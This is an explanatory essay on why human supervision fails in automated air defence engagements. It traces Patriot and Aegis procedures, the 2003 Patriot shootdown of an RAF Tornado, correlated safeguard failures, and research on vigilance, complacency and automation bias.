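# Why human-machine interaction causes failures in automated use-of-force decisions

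## What happens between a radar detection and a shot, and where do people come in?

Air defence systems find aircraft and missiles with radar and destroy them with missiles. Since the 1980s, computers in the larger systems have been able to do nearly all of this work. Two of the best known are Patriot, a truck-mounted system that the US Army and many allied forces use, and Aegis, which the US Navy and several other navies carry on their warships. The people at the consoles are there to watch the automated process, supply information it lacks, and stop it if it goes wrong.

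Operators do not always stop a machine's mistake in time, and sometimes the mistake is their own. In 1988 the Aegis cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner with 290 people aboard. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18 within two weeks of each other. Such losses of one's own or allied forces are called friendly fire, or fratricide in military reports. Accidents like these usually have several causes, such as a machine error, an action or omission by the crew, the mode the system was in, or a fault in equipment elsewhere. Understanding how these causes combine requires some knowledge of how an ordinary engagement works.

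### From echo to intercept

An engagement starts with an echo. The radar sends out pulses of radio energy, something in the sky reflects them, and the computer works out distance and direction from the returning signal. One echo means little. When several in a row fit a single moving object, the computer opens a track, which is the record it keeps of that object: its position, speed, height and presumed identity. The track appears on the operators' screens as a symbol, and from then on the crew deals with the symbol. Neighbouring units send tracks of their own over data links, so a symbol may stand for something that the crew's own radar has never detected. It may also stand for nothing. Hawley (2017), in *Patriot Wars*, traces a false missile track that preceded the loss of the F/A-18 to electromagnetic interference. (John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory,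 had by then worked on Patriot for more than 35 years.)

People influence detection mostly beforehand, by choosing where the radar stands and which part of the sky it searches. Once a track exists, an operator can call up its data and ask a neighbouring unit whether its radar shows the same object.

The computer then classifies the track by comparing its speed, height and flight path with stored criteria for different kinds of object. Something falling steeply at several times the speed of sound fits the pattern of a ballistic missile. Something diving fast towards the battery may fit that of an anti-radiation missile, which homes on radar emissions and so threatens the battery itself. Because the computer is matching behaviour and the radar can't show an aircraft's markings, an aircraft can match the pattern of a missile, as the Tornado did. An operator can look at the same figures and doubt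 the match, and Hawley reports that since 2003 the Army has taught Patriot trainees how to question the system's classification.

The separate task of identification is to decide whether an object is friendly, hostile, neutral or unknown. The main tool is identification friend or foe (IFF), a radio system in which an interrogator working with the radar sends a coded signal and a transponder in the aircraft automatically sends a coded reply. Some codes are open, and airliners also use them for air traffic control, so a reply in those codes proves little about allegiance. Other codes are encrypted, and a valid reply is strong evidence that the aircraft is friendly because only an aircraft with the right keys can reply correctly.

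A missing reply proves much less than a valid one. The aircraft may be hostile, but its transponder may also be broken or switched off, its keys may be out of date, its fuselage may be blocking the antenna, or the interrogator on the ground may be faulty. Crews and computers therefore also use other clues, such as whether the object is keeping to an air route or to a corridor set aside for returning friendly aircraft. Hawley's chart of the Patriot decision cycle places the human contribution at this stage, in outside information and context. For example, an operator who knows that friendly bombers are due back at that hour can change the label by hand, even if the track record doesn't include that information.

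When several tracks need attention at once, the computer ranks them by urgency. It estimates where each object is heading, how soon it will arrive, and how long an interceptor could still reach it. Planners influence the ranking beforehand by listing the places to defend, and the crew can depart from it. If the computer misclassifies a friendly aircraft as an incoming missile, it puts that aircraft at the top of the list, which leaves the crew the least time to check the track that most needs checking.

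The decision to fire depends on the rules of engagement as well as the label. These rules are the orders that set out when a unit may shoot, and they can require permission from a higher headquarters, with an exception for self-defence. Somebody has to judge whether the object is hostile and whether the rules make it a valid target. What happens next depends on the computer's mode, which the next part describes, and on the launchers. A launcher on standby cannot fire in any mode.

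After launch, the interceptor flies towards a predicted meeting point. Patriot's PAC-3 missile, which destroys its target by colliding with it, turns on its own seeker as it gets close. The seeker homes on what it finds there, which may not be the object the crew meant to hit. An operator can still abort the missile in flight. In American air defence procedure, the order for this is "hold fire", which stops the engagement and destroys missiles already in the air. The confusingly similar order "cease fire" stops further launches but lets those missiles continue. The chance of an abort is small because the flight is short and an operator who judged the target valid at launch needs new information to change that judgement.

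### Two modes, and what a supervisor does

In Patriot's semi-automatic mode, the system recommends a shot and fires only if a person approves, while in automatic mode it fires unless a person stops it. The steps up to that point are much the same. A distracted or undecided crew lets a real missile through in semi-automatic mode and fails to stop a mistaken shot in automatic mode.

Engineers call the crew's role in automatic mode supervisory control. A person sets goals, monitors an automated process and intervenes when needed, but does not steer it directly. This person is often described as "on the loop", while a person "in the loop" must give approval before the system acts. Scharre (2016), in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, adds a third arrangement, "out of the loop", in which nobody can observe the system and correct it in time. In his account, risk depends on the time between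 the start of a failure and its correction. A supervisor has to notice that something is wrong, understand it and work out what to do, while a fast system keeps acting. A supervisor who needs thirty seconds to see why they should intervene in a twenty-second engagement is out of the loop in practice, even if they have the authority to intervene.

Patriot's automatic mode makes the supervisor's task harder than it could be. Hawley describes the mode as mostly all-or-none, with few "decision leverage points" at which operators can influence an engagement while it runs. He attributes this partly to the system's origins. One of the contractor's engineers told him that the control logic was adapted from Safeguard, an American system of the early 1970s for shooting down nuclear-armed ballistic missiles. Safeguard was meant to intercept a nuclear salvo at the edge of space, where little could be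 confused with a warhead and commanders would have tolerated almost any risk. Patriot operates lower, in airspace it shares with friendly aircraft. Hawley's early studies found its engagement rules too "brittle" for that setting, meaning unreliable in unusual or ambiguous situations. When the Army fielded Patriot in 1984, its guidance was to leave automatic mode off against all threats, including ordinary air threats.

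Ballistic missiles leave much less time to respond than aircraft do. The Iraqi Scuds of 1991 came down at roughly 1.7 kilometres a second, fast enough to cross 100 kilometres in about a minute, while an airliner needs between six and seven. Within that minute the system has to establish a track, classify it, predict the point of impact, choose a launcher and time the shot. In a delay of a tenth of a second, the missile travels another 170 metres. Hawley considers the process too complex and too short for a person to take part in directly. He argues that if many missiles arrive together, even a crew that only supervises can do harm by supervising too closely and denying the system the latitude it needs. Upgrades that began in 1988 had given Patriot a limited ability against short-range ballistic missiles, and in the Gulf War crews switched to automatic and used it.

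So the case for automation is sound for ballistic missiles. But the same battery uses the same radar to detect aircraft, and a crew can have automatic fire switched on for ballistic missiles in airspace where friendly aircraft are flying. Classification therefore matters more than it seems to. With automatic fire on, once the computer classifies a track as a ballistic missile, the battery fires unless the crew stops it.

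### Who sits where

The crew of a Patriot battery controls engagements from the engagement control station, a cramped shelter on the back of a truck. Two operators sit at consoles. One is the tactical control officer, usually a junior officer, who is in charge of the engagement, and the other is an enlisted tactical control assistant. A third soldier handles communications. Nobody sits at the radar or the launchers during an engagement, because the station controls them remotely. The crew relies almost entirely on the screens to see what is in the air, and hears about events elsewhere over the radio.

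Several batteries report to a battalion, whose command shelter, the information and coordination central, has similar consoles. There a tactical director and an assistant watch the combined picture, divide targets among the batteries and pass on orders. The battalion reports to the air force authority that controls the airspace because, as Hawley explains, Army units of this type work under the operational control of the US Air Force. In early 2003 a battery could fire in self-defence without asking permission. The Air Force withdrew that permission after the second shootdown, and Hawley wrote in 2017 that it still held the authority for any Patriot shot. He doubted that this could work against ballistic missiles, which often leave too little time to ask.

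An Aegis ship spreads the work over many more people. They sit in the combat information centre, a darkened room, and talk over headsets on several internal channels. The captain and the tactical action officer, who can direct the ship's weapons on the captain's behalf, face large displays of the surrounding sea and air. An anti-air warfare coordinator runs the air battle. An identification supervisor tries to identify unknown tracks, partly by using IFF, while other operators listen for radar emissions, guide friendly fighters and call unidentified aircraft by radio. A missile system supervisor handles the launch. The crew can also let the computer fire under rules they have entered and activated beforehand. Having more people gives the crew more chances to catch an error, but it also means that the officer who decides often relies on a spoken summary of what someone else has read off a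 screen.

### When a shot counts as unintended

All these people are there to prevent what the US military calls an unintended engagement. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), Directive 3000.09, defines this as the use of force against people or objects that "commanders or operators did not intend to be the targets" of US operations, including collateral damage beyond what the law of war, the rules of engagement and the commander's intent allow. The directive replaced the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2012), whose definition was nearly the same but referred to human operators and not to commanders. The new version also drops the word "human" before "operator" elsewhere, as Human Rights Watch (2023) noted, though it defines an operator as a person.

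A presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 gave the department 90 days to update the directive again, with the aim of removing barriers to rapid deployment. A week later, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) warned in a letter to the defence secretary that weaker safeguards would risk friendly fire and civilian deaths. He treated the 2023 text as the policy then in force.

Both versions of the directive aim to minimise failures that could lead to unintended engagements, and the causes they list have hardly changed. The 2012 list, as quoted by the Federation of American Scientists, includes human error, failures of human-machine interaction, software errors, jamming and unanticipated situations on the battlefield. The 2023 directive states that the goal is an acceptable level of risk, since a weapon could avoid all unintended engagements by never firing. It also exempts some weapons from the senior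 review it requires for other autonomous weapons. The exemptions include supervised systems that defend bases and crewed ships against time-critical or saturation attacks, provided they select only materiel targets. This description fits Patriot's automatic mode and Aegis well.

Because the definition rests on intention, it is unclear how it applies when a crew fires at a friendly aircraft in the belief that it is a missile. The engagement should count as unintended, because the crew meant to hit a missile and no missile was there. A directive that lists human error among the causes of failure can also hardly be meant to exclude mistaken belief. On a literal reading, though, one could call the engagement intended, since the crew did mean to hit that track.

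So the term covers quite different events. The system may do something nobody wanted, such as firing in automatic mode at a track it has misclassified, before anyone understands what is happening. A person may look at a track, wrongly conclude that it is a valid target, and approve the shot, whether or not the computer has mislabeled it. Or a person may unknowingly trigger a shot through an action that would have been harmless in another mode. In the F/A-18 case, an order to ready the launchers had the effect of an order to fire.

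This distinction affects which safeguards work. Requiring approval for every shot guards against a system that fires on its own, but does little when the approver makes the same mistake as the computer. Extra time helps an approver who has doubts, but not an officer who doesn't know that his order will launch a missile.

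## Why did several safeguards fail together when a Patriot battery shot down an RAF Tornado?

Early on 23 March 2003, two RAF Tornados were flying back to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. The second, serial number ZG710, had just started its descent when an American Patriot missile hit it at 17,938 feet. The pilot, Kevin Main, and the navigator, Dave Williams, died instantly. It was 2.48 a.m. in Kuwait but not yet midnight in Greenwich, so British records date the loss to 22 March.

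The Patriot crew thought they were shooting at an anti-radiation missile heading for their radar. An IFF reply from the aircraft or information from other units could have corrected this mistake. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), the most detailed official account, summarises the findings of an RAF board of inquiry. The board had access to the wreckage, the aircraft's data recorder and statements from British and American witnesses, and it found eight contributory factors. Caplin (2004), the junior defence minister who presented the findings to Parliament, said that no single cause was to blame. But some of the eight factors were connected, which made them more likely to occur together.

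### The engagement

The battery was there to stop ballistic missiles. The Defense Science Board (2005), an advisory committee to the US Secretary of Defense, reviewed Patriot's performance in the war and noted that it had no assigned role against aircraft, although batteries could defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles.

Scharre's *Army of None* (2018) describes the crew's difficult circumstances. The officer in charge was a 22-year-old second lieutenant who had just finished training. The Army had attached her battery to an unfamiliar battalion and given it older equipment than the crew had trained on. At 1.30 that morning, an American sergeant threw a grenade into a command tent at a nearby base. Nobody knew whether more attacks would follow, so soldiers went out to guard the battery's perimeter. That left the lieutenant and two enlisted soldiers in the control station.

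A little over an hour later, a symbol on their screen showed an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. They interrogated the track and got no IFF reply. The lieutenant asked other Patriot units whether they could see the missile. None could, but their radars might not have been positioned to detect it. She had no reports of coalition aircraft in the area. The crew fired, the track disappeared, and they finished their shift believing they had destroyed an enemy missile. The board found that they had followed the rules of engagement for self-defence.

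### How one silent transponder weakened two safeguards

The computer's criteria for anti-radiation missiles were very broad because they covered the many types available around the world, and a Tornado descending towards an airfield met them. The board thought the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the known threat from Iraq, though tighter criteria could miss a real missile.

The computer's classification was based on the lack of an IFF reply as well as the flight path. The board concluded that a reply in Mode 4, the encrypted form of IFF, would have prevented both the classification and the engagement. The classification and the crew's IFF check were therefore not independent. When the crew interrogated the same transponder, they could only get no reply again, which looked like confirmation but added no new evidence.

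The reason the transponder did not respond is uncertain. The ground crew had tested Mode 4 before the engines started, and an RAF unit that regularly checked departing aircraft reported no fault. The navigator checked the IFF switches at the right times during the flight. Yet the board found no firm evidence that the transponder had responded to any interrogation during the mission. Its best explanation was a power failure that might not trigger a cockpit warning. *Army of None* also suggests the crew may have switched the IFF off over Iraq and forgotten to switch it back on, but the board considered and rejected this.

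A transponder can fail to reply even when its switch is in the right position. Main and Williams could use the procedures for returning with a failed IFF only if they knew about the failure. The RAF commander who reviewed the findings therefore recommended a live test after every take-off, in which a control authority would interrogate the aircraft and check that it replied. He also wanted the cockpit warning to cover every kind of IFF failure.

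The battery could also have interrogated the aircraft in Mode 1, an unencrypted code that all coalition aircraft used in Iraq. But it had not loaded the codes, and the board counted this as a contributory factor. It is hard to tell how much difference they would have made. A Mode 1 reply might have saved the aircraft if only Mode 4 had failed, but if the transponder had lost all power, it would have answered in neither mode.

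### The missing communications equipment

The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach battalion headquarters only by radio relay through a neighbouring battery, which had voice and data links. *Army of None* instead attributes the isolation to the battery's older equipment, which could not exchange data with the battalion's newer model. Both explanations may be true, and either would have left the crew with only voice communication.

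The board calls this "autonomous" operation, meaning that the battery was working apart from its battalion. The term does not indicate whether the battery fired automatically. The trade publication FlightGlobal reported that the missing equipment restricted the battery to "autonomous mode", which is easy to misread as a firing mode.

Without a data link, the crew could not see the wider air picture. According to an article on The Cove, an Australian Army website, the other Tornado's IFF was working. A connected crew could have known that ZG710 was one of a pair and was following the published return procedure. The board thought that a crew with a fuller picture would have been more likely to recognise a friendly aircraft with a broken IFF, and that the battery's isolation might have contributed to its difficulty in getting the Mode 1 codes. The lieutenant's radio query was a poor substitute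 for a shared picture because she asked about a missile, and a unit tracking a friendly aircraft would have had to realise that she meant that aircraft.

The rules of engagement made the battery's isolation more dangerous. Its crew could fire in self-defence only if the track was an anti-radiation missile, and they had very little information to check whether it was. The board concluded that the rules were not robust enough to protect a misclassified friendly aircraft.

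Training added to the problem by teaching Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. This encourages automation bias, in which people rely on a machine's output more than its reliability warrants. Crews practised against generic threats, with little attention to Iraq's own weapons or to false alarms. In the board's view, if the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

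Some of the failures were unrelated to the missing equipment. Even with full communications, the transponder would still have been silent and the criteria would still have been too broad. ZG710 also followed return procedures that did not account for where the Patriot batteries were or which areas their missiles covered.

The board's findings suggest that the failures of automated identification, IFF and the human operator were linked. The computer used the missing IFF reply in its classification, and the operator relied on both the missing reply and the classification without the information to check either. Scharre's 2016 report instead calls the three failures "separate, independent".

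### How long did the crew have, and did a person fire?

Sources disagree about how much time the crew had. The Ministry of Defence summary gives about one minute to decide whether to engage, while *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) gives less than ten seconds. The Cove, without citing a source, gives three minutes between the classification and the destruction of the aircraft. That interval includes the missile's flight, so it is compatible with the Ministry's figure.

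The board's figure of a minute is better supported than Hawley's ten seconds. The board reconstructed this engagement, whereas Hawley mentions the Tornado in passing, as an example of how little time crews have against ballistic missiles, and the computer had not classified the Tornado as one. A minute also fits the lieutenant's radio query better, because she could hardly have asked other units and waited for their answers in ten seconds. The two figures may measure different things, such as the time available and the time the crew actually took, but neither source explains the difference. If the crew had only ten seconds, better training could have done little for them. With a minute, they had some time to doubt the label, so the training and the missing information matter more.

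It is also unclear which mode the battery was in. Scharre says it was in semi-automatic mode, and the board's account agrees, since it describes a crew who had to decide whether to engage and who "launched the missile". But in *Patriot Missile Supervisory Control Study*, a set of slides from an MIT course, Bertuccelli (2004) describes the shootdowns as "believed to be" in automatic mode. The Defense Science Board calls Patriot's operating protocol in the war "largely automatic". In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley writes that after the Tornado was shot down, units put their launchers on standby so that the system could "remain in automatic engagement mode".

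These accounts conflict less than they seem to, because Patriot can have different settings for different threats. According to *Army of None*, units sometimes used automatic fire against ballistic missiles, and after the Tornado was shot down the Army ordered them to use manual approval for anti-radiation missiles. So the battery could have been set to fire automatically at ballistic missiles but to require a person's approval for anti-radiation missiles. The Army's order suggests that some units had been using automatic fire against anti-radiation missiles as well. But a person most likely approved this shot, because the board, which had the witness statements, describes a decision by the crew, and Bertuccelli gives no evidence for his statement.

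### When safeguards fail for the same reason

A simple calculation shows how much a shared cause can matter. The numbers are illustrative and are not estimates for Patriot. Suppose that three safeguards each fail one time in 100, and that the failures are independent, so that the failure of one does not make the others more likely to fail. All three then fail together once in a million cases:

1/100 × 1/100 × 1/100 = 1/1,000,000

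Now suppose that a battery is cut off from its headquarters 5% of the time, and that each safeguard then fails one time in four. The rest of the time, the safeguards work as before. The chance that all three fail together is

0.05 × (1/4)³ + 0.95 × (1/100)³ ≈ 0.00078

or about once in 1,300 cases. That is nearly 800 times as often as before.

Part of the increase comes from each safeguard failing more often on average, 2.2% of the time instead of 1%. But three independent safeguards with a failure rate of 2.2% would fail together only about once in 94,000 cases. The remaining factor of more than 70 arises because the failures tend to happen at the same time. Testing each safeguard separately would reveal the 2.2% failure rate but not this tendency to fail together.

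In the example, 99.9% of the triple failures happen while the battery is cut off. Trials with connected batteries would hardly ever reveal the problem, and improving the safeguards of connected batteries would do almost nothing to reduce it. It would help much more to keep batteries connected, or to restrict what they may shoot at when they are cut off. However, the restriction would make an isolated battery easier for a real anti-radiation missile to destroy, because the battery would have to hold its fire.

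Patriot batteries were often poorly connected to other units, and the one that shot down the Tornado was an extreme case. The Defense Science Board found that the links and software needed to combine tracks from Patriot, Aegis and airborne radar aircraft were "simply not there". A battery's closest connection was to its battalion headquarters, and even that was sometimes weak.

### Thousands of friendly flights for every missile

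IFF problems also extended well beyond this one aircraft. The Defense Science Board found that Mode 4 had performed "very poorly" in the war, though the public summary gives no failure rate and the full report is classified. Training exercises had shown the same weakness, and the task force was puzzled that a robust fix had never attracted enough support. It wanted the military to repair Mode 4 and add other protection, such as safe corridors for returning aircraft.

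Poor IFF was especially dangerous because Patriot crews had so many friendly aircraft to identify. In 30 days the coalition flew about 41,000 sorties, while Patriot units engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles, or roughly 4,600 sorties per missile. The Defense Science Board gives the ratio as 4,000 to 1. Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* explains that the coalition had quickly won control of the air, so crews saw large numbers of allied aircraft instead of the large missile attacks they might have faced.

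When real missiles are so rare, even a very accurate system gives many false warnings. Suppose, again with illustrative numbers, that there are 4,000 friendly sorties for every enemy missile. The system mistakes a friendly aircraft for a missile on only one sortie in 10,000, and it correctly labels 99% of real missiles. For each missile that the enemy fires, there will be on average 0.99 correct "missile" labels and 4,000 × 1/10,000 = 0.4 false ones. The share of false labels is

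0.4 / (0.4 + 0.99) ≈ 29%

If there were as many missiles as friendly sorties, only about one in 10,000 of the same system's "missile" labels would be wrong. A crew that had trained mostly with simulated attacks could therefore have good reason to trust the system, but be badly wrong to trust it as much in Iraq.

The actual ratio of 41,000 to 9 would raise the false share to about 32%. The calculation also assumes only one chance of a mistake per sortie, but several of the roughly 60 Patriot fire units might each detect the same aircraft more than once. The Defense Science Board put the possible observations of friendly aircraft "in the millions". If each sortie gave ten chances of a false label and each missile still counted once, about 80% of the "missile" labels would be false.

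If an independent second check cleared 99% of the wrongly labelled aircraft, the share of labels that were wrong in the first example would fall from 29% to about 0.4%. Another IFF interrogation cannot provide such a check when the transponder is not working.

An anti-radiation missile label was probably even less likely to be correct. By Hawley's count, US Patriot units engaged 11 targets in the war: nine ballistic missiles, the Tornado, and the US Navy F/A-18, which the system had labelled a ballistic missile. So the Tornado was the only target they engaged as an anti-radiation missile. If Iraq fired no anti-radiation missiles, every such label in the war was false, however accurate the system was.

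### Two out of eleven

Two of Patriot's 11 engagements were friendly-fire shootdowns, a rate of 18% that Hawley calls unacceptable. *Army of None* gives 25% (three of 12) because it also counts an incident in which an American F-16 fired at a Patriot radar. The lower figure better measures Patriot's own mistakes, since Patriot was the target in the F-16 incident.

But neither percentage is a reliable estimate of the risk. For two events in 11, a standard 95% confidence interval runs from about 2% to 52%. That range assumes every engagement carried the same risk, but an isolated battery facing an aircraft whose transponder wasn't working was not a typical case. The rate also depends on how many missiles Iraq fired. If Patriot had engaged 90 ballistic missiles and made the same two mistakes, the rate would have been about 2%, but the same number of friendly aircraft would have been lost.

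Sorties are a more useful measure for aircrews. Two losses in 41,000 sorties is about one in 20,500, but with so few events the 95% interval runs from roughly one in 170,000 to one in 5,700. The Army also had evidence from operational tests, which are trials under realistic conditions with ordinary crews. Hawley reports that a series of these tests had already shown that Patriot could misclassify tracks. The operators' training had not covered this.

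## Why do human supervisors accept wrong machine recommendations?

The crew that shot down the Tornado saw the track's label, checked it with the means they had, and believed it. Other supervisors never notice that anything needs checking. Psychologists have four explanations for why people accept a machine's mistakes, which are easy to confuse because the outcome is the same in each.

One reason is declining vigilance. People who watch a quiet screen for a long time get worse at spotting the rare event they are watching for. Another is complacency, in which an alert operator stops checking after a long run of correct results. Automation bias, in the narrow sense, arises at the moment of decision, when a person gives the machine's answer more weight than it deserves. Finally, people who no longer do a task themselves lose track of the situation and eventually lose the skill, so they may look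 closely at a wrong label and still not see what is wrong with it.

Addressing one of these causes may not help with the others. For example, a well-rested operator can still be complacent, and an operator who doubts a recommendation can still lack the skill to find the error.

### Watching for something that rarely happens

In 1943 the Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth why radar operators on its aircraft were missing German submarines. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* (Hemmerich, Luna et al., 2025) describes how he recreated their working conditions in a laboratory. Observers watched a pointer move in regular steps, like a clock hand, against a plain white background and had to report its occasional double jumps. During a two-hour watch, their accuracy fell by about 10% in the first half hour and then more slowly. The early loss is modest, but it happens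 so soon that halving an eight-hour shift would not prevent it.

Mackworth also found that a half-hour break, a telephone call or feedback on performance reduced or removed the decline, according to *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025), a review of 75 years of this research. Urging people to be especially attentive had no effect. In a later experiment, a 30-second interruption every five minutes greatly reduced the decline.

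Researchers still disagree about what declines. Many use signal detection theory, which separates a person's sensitivity (how well they can tell a target from everything else) from their criterion (how much evidence they want before they report one). Detections fall if sensitivity drops, if the criterion becomes stricter, or if the person stops looking. In 1963 one pair of researchers blamed the criterion and another pair blamed sensitivity. Hemmerich and colleagues report that several recent studies point to a stricter criterion and to lapses of attention. If so, some tired observers see the target but aren't sure enough to report it.

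Rare targets have a similar effect. Klein and Feltmate describe an experiment in which targets appeared on 2% to 36% of trials. When targets were rarer, observers caught a smaller share of them and raised fewer false alarms. A supervisor's targets are the machine's mistakes, which are very rare if the machine is good. So the better the machine is, the less likely its supervisor may be to speak up about a mistake they half suspect.

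After the 2003 shootdowns, Major General Michael Vane, then head of the US Army's air defence branch, asked for help. Hawley recalls that Vane described the job as 23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic, and wanted to know how to "establish vigilance at the proper time".

Lapses in vigilance probably explain less about the shootdowns than his question suggests. Patriot's computer detects tracks and alerts the operator to them, so even a bored operator is unlikely to miss a supposed missile. Operators are more likely to lose track of context, such as which friendly flights are due back or which data link has failed, and then need that knowledge in a minute of panic. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado was already on alert after the grenade attack that night and reacted promptly.

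### Learning not to check

In 1993 Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh compared automation of constant reliability with automation of varying reliability, in what became the standard experiment on complacency. David Lyell and Enrico Coiera later reviewed the research on automation bias and concluded that people made significantly more errors when the automation was constantly highly accurate than when its accuracy varied (quoted in Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, *What is Human in Judgment?*, 2026). A likely reason is that people who often see the automation fail keep checking it.

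Checking less is not always irrational. If a machine is wrong once in 1,000 times, an operator who checks everything makes 999 unnecessary checks for every useful one. But a good record proves less than it seems to. A machine that is wrong 1% of the time still has about a 5% chance of getting 300 results in a row right:

0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.049

An operator who has seen 300 correct results can't rule out an error rate of nearly 1%. A system's record in one setting also may not predict its performance in another. Patriot's success against Iraqi Scuds in 1991 was poor evidence of how it would treat friendly aircraft in the crowded airspace of 2003.

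In the laboratory, people become complacent by working with a reliable machine, but Patriot crews seem to have learned complacency mainly from the Army. Most crews had no record of their own to judge the system by, because few fired at a ballistic missile in the 2003 war. Hawley traces their trust to the Gulf War, which left the Army very pleased with Patriot despite anecdotal reports of near misses with friendly aircraft in automatic mode. In 1984 the Army had told crews to leave that mode off. By 2002 its guidance made automatic engagement the default, according to *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024).

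### Deciding with the answer already on the screen

Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, tested how readily people change a decision when a machine disagrees. They asked participants to imagine directing drone strikes and reminded them that mistakes could kill children. In each of 12 trials, participants saw eight images for 650 milliseconds each, four marked with an enemy symbol and four with a civilian symbol. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to say which symbol it had carried.

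A robot then agreed or disagreed with the participant's answer. The participant could change it before choosing whether to fire a missile. The robot had warned participants that it could be wrong, but nobody told them its advice was random.

In the first experiment, 135 people in a laboratory gave correct initial answers 72.1% of the time. When the robot disagreed, they reversed their answer in 58.3% of cases, and their accuracy on those trials fell to 53.8%. In the second experiment, 423 people online reversed 67.3% of their answers when the robot disagreed, and their accuracy fell from 65.0% to 41.3%, which is worse than chance. Whether the robot was in the room or on a screen made no difference, and making it more humanlike had only a small effect.

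The participants may have been less gullible than these figures suggest. Nobody told them during the task whether their answers were right, so they couldn't discover that the advice was useless. Their average confidence in their first answers was about 55 out of 100. If that roughly means a 55% chance of being right, they would have expected even a perfect adviser to disagree with them 45% of the time, so a robot that disagreed half the time would not have seemed broken. They also gave up correct answers less readily than wrong ones, so they were not simply obeying.

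The experiments show how easily uncertain people defer to a machine they know little about. Because the participants got no feedback, the experiments don't show that people stick with a machine they have seen fail. A Patriot crew can be in much the same position, since it may get no feedback either, like the crew that shot down the Tornado that night.

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) gave 9,000 adults in nine countries a task closer to air defence. Each person saw ten pictures of aircraft and had seven or ten seconds per picture to decide from the shape of the wings and tail whether the aircraft was friendly or hostile. In most rounds they then received a recommendation, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. Horowitz and Kahn described the adviser as either extensively tested or still being tested, and randomly varied whether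 its advice was correct.

In Horowitz and Kahn's study, people who knew a little about AI deferred to it most. The estimated chance of switching answers after AI advice was 20% for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25% for those with somewhat more, and 16% for those with the most. The differences were modest, and switching was not always a mistake, since some of the advice was right. But if the same pattern holds for a particular machine, the operators most at risk of accepting its wrong recommendations are those who know how to run it but not how it fails.

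### Can students and volunteers stand in for a crew?

Horowitz and Kahn thought the general public could stand in for military personnel in this task. They argued that fairly junior personnel do this kind of identification, and that there was no reason to expect them to do it differently from the public.

Kahn and colleagues then gave the same task to 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point in May 2025. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were aged 25 or younger and had attended university. In the easier rounds, where the picture showed enough to check the advice, the cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9% of all trials and the comparison group in 9.0%. Counting only the trials in which the AI was wrong, the estimated rates were 8.3% and 18.2%.

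So the public was a poor guide to how often cadets would make this mistake. One possible reason is that the cadets were better at the task. They got 77% of the practice pictures right, while the matched public got 52%, barely better than guessing. Someone who is guessing has little reason to refuse advice. But the difference in how often the two groups made the mistake remained when Kahn and colleagues adjusted for practice scores and knowledge of AI. They suspect that military training helped, though they could not show it. The two surveys were also three years apart, and fewer than half of the invited cadets completed theirs.

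The cadets also paid more attention than the matched public to how well tested the adviser was. They switched in 8.5% of trials when it was described as extensively tested and in 4.6% when it was described as still being tested, while the public hardly distinguished between the two. Adjusting trust in this way is sensible as long as the description is accurate. The Army encouraged Patriot crews to believe that the system was reliable, so officers who based their trust on what they were told would have trusted it too much.

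None of these experiments involved a long watch, radio traffic, a commander waiting for a decision or a real weapon. Holbrook and colleagues acknowledge that their task bears no resemblance to real military procedures. Research on moral advice from AI has a similar weakness. *Robots in the moral loop* (2025), a field study of AI advisers in military decisions, notes that most of the evidence comes from one-off laboratory encounters.

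Kahn and colleagues also could not test what people miss when a machine raises no alert. This matters for Patriot's automatic mode, where a supervisor accepts a wrong shot by doing nothing. Research they cite found that people blame harmful inaction less than harmful action, even when the outcome is the same. That might make it easier for a supervisor to let a doubtful shot go ahead than to approve one, although nobody in these experiments faced that choice.

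The experiments are good evidence that people defer to wrong advice, especially when they are unsure of their own judgement, but they can't show how often a Patriot crew would defer. A trained crew may know enough to reject a wrong label, or may have learned in training not to question it.

### Losing the picture and the skill

Hawley, Mares and Giammanco (2005), in *The Human Side of Automation*, divide the problems of supervisory control into loss of situational awareness and loss of skill. An operator can lose situational awareness within a single shift. Someone who identifies every track by hand gets to know the traffic as they work, but a supervisor who has left this to the computer may have to work out the whole situation when something goes wrong. Hawley says there is considerable evidence that such supervisors are slower to notice a problem and to act on it.

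Loss of skill develops more slowly and is harder to notice, because the machine does the routine work. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* gives the example of Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice caused inconsistent speed readings, the autopilot switched off, and the pilots stalled the aircraft. Some people concluded that automation had left pilots with too little practice flying by hand. But the crew also faced a confusing flurry of warnings, so it is unclear how much lost skill contributed.

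People can also pick up a machine's mistakes. In *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* (2023), participants who had classified items with the help of a biased AI kept making the same kind of error when they worked without it. They seemed to have learned the AI's rule, because they did not improve over the later trials, and they probably would have if they had only needed time to adjust to working alone. If this happens in air defence, an operator who has learned the job from a faulty classifier may make the same errors and therefore be a poor check on it.

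Simulator practice should help with both problems, but Hawley points out that extreme situations, where a person most needs to step in, are hard to rehearse. He also rejects the common belief that automation reduces the need for training. To know when to intervene, an operator has to understand both the situation in the air and how the computer reaches its conclusions.

### What the Army taught its crews

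Investigators had already reconstructed the two shootdowns. Vane wanted to know how the air defence branch had got into a position where the shootdowns were almost inevitable. His question led to the Patriot Vigilance project at the Army Research Laboratory. For most of the summer and autumn of 2004, Hawley's team read the investigation reports, interviewed people who knew the system and watched crews train.

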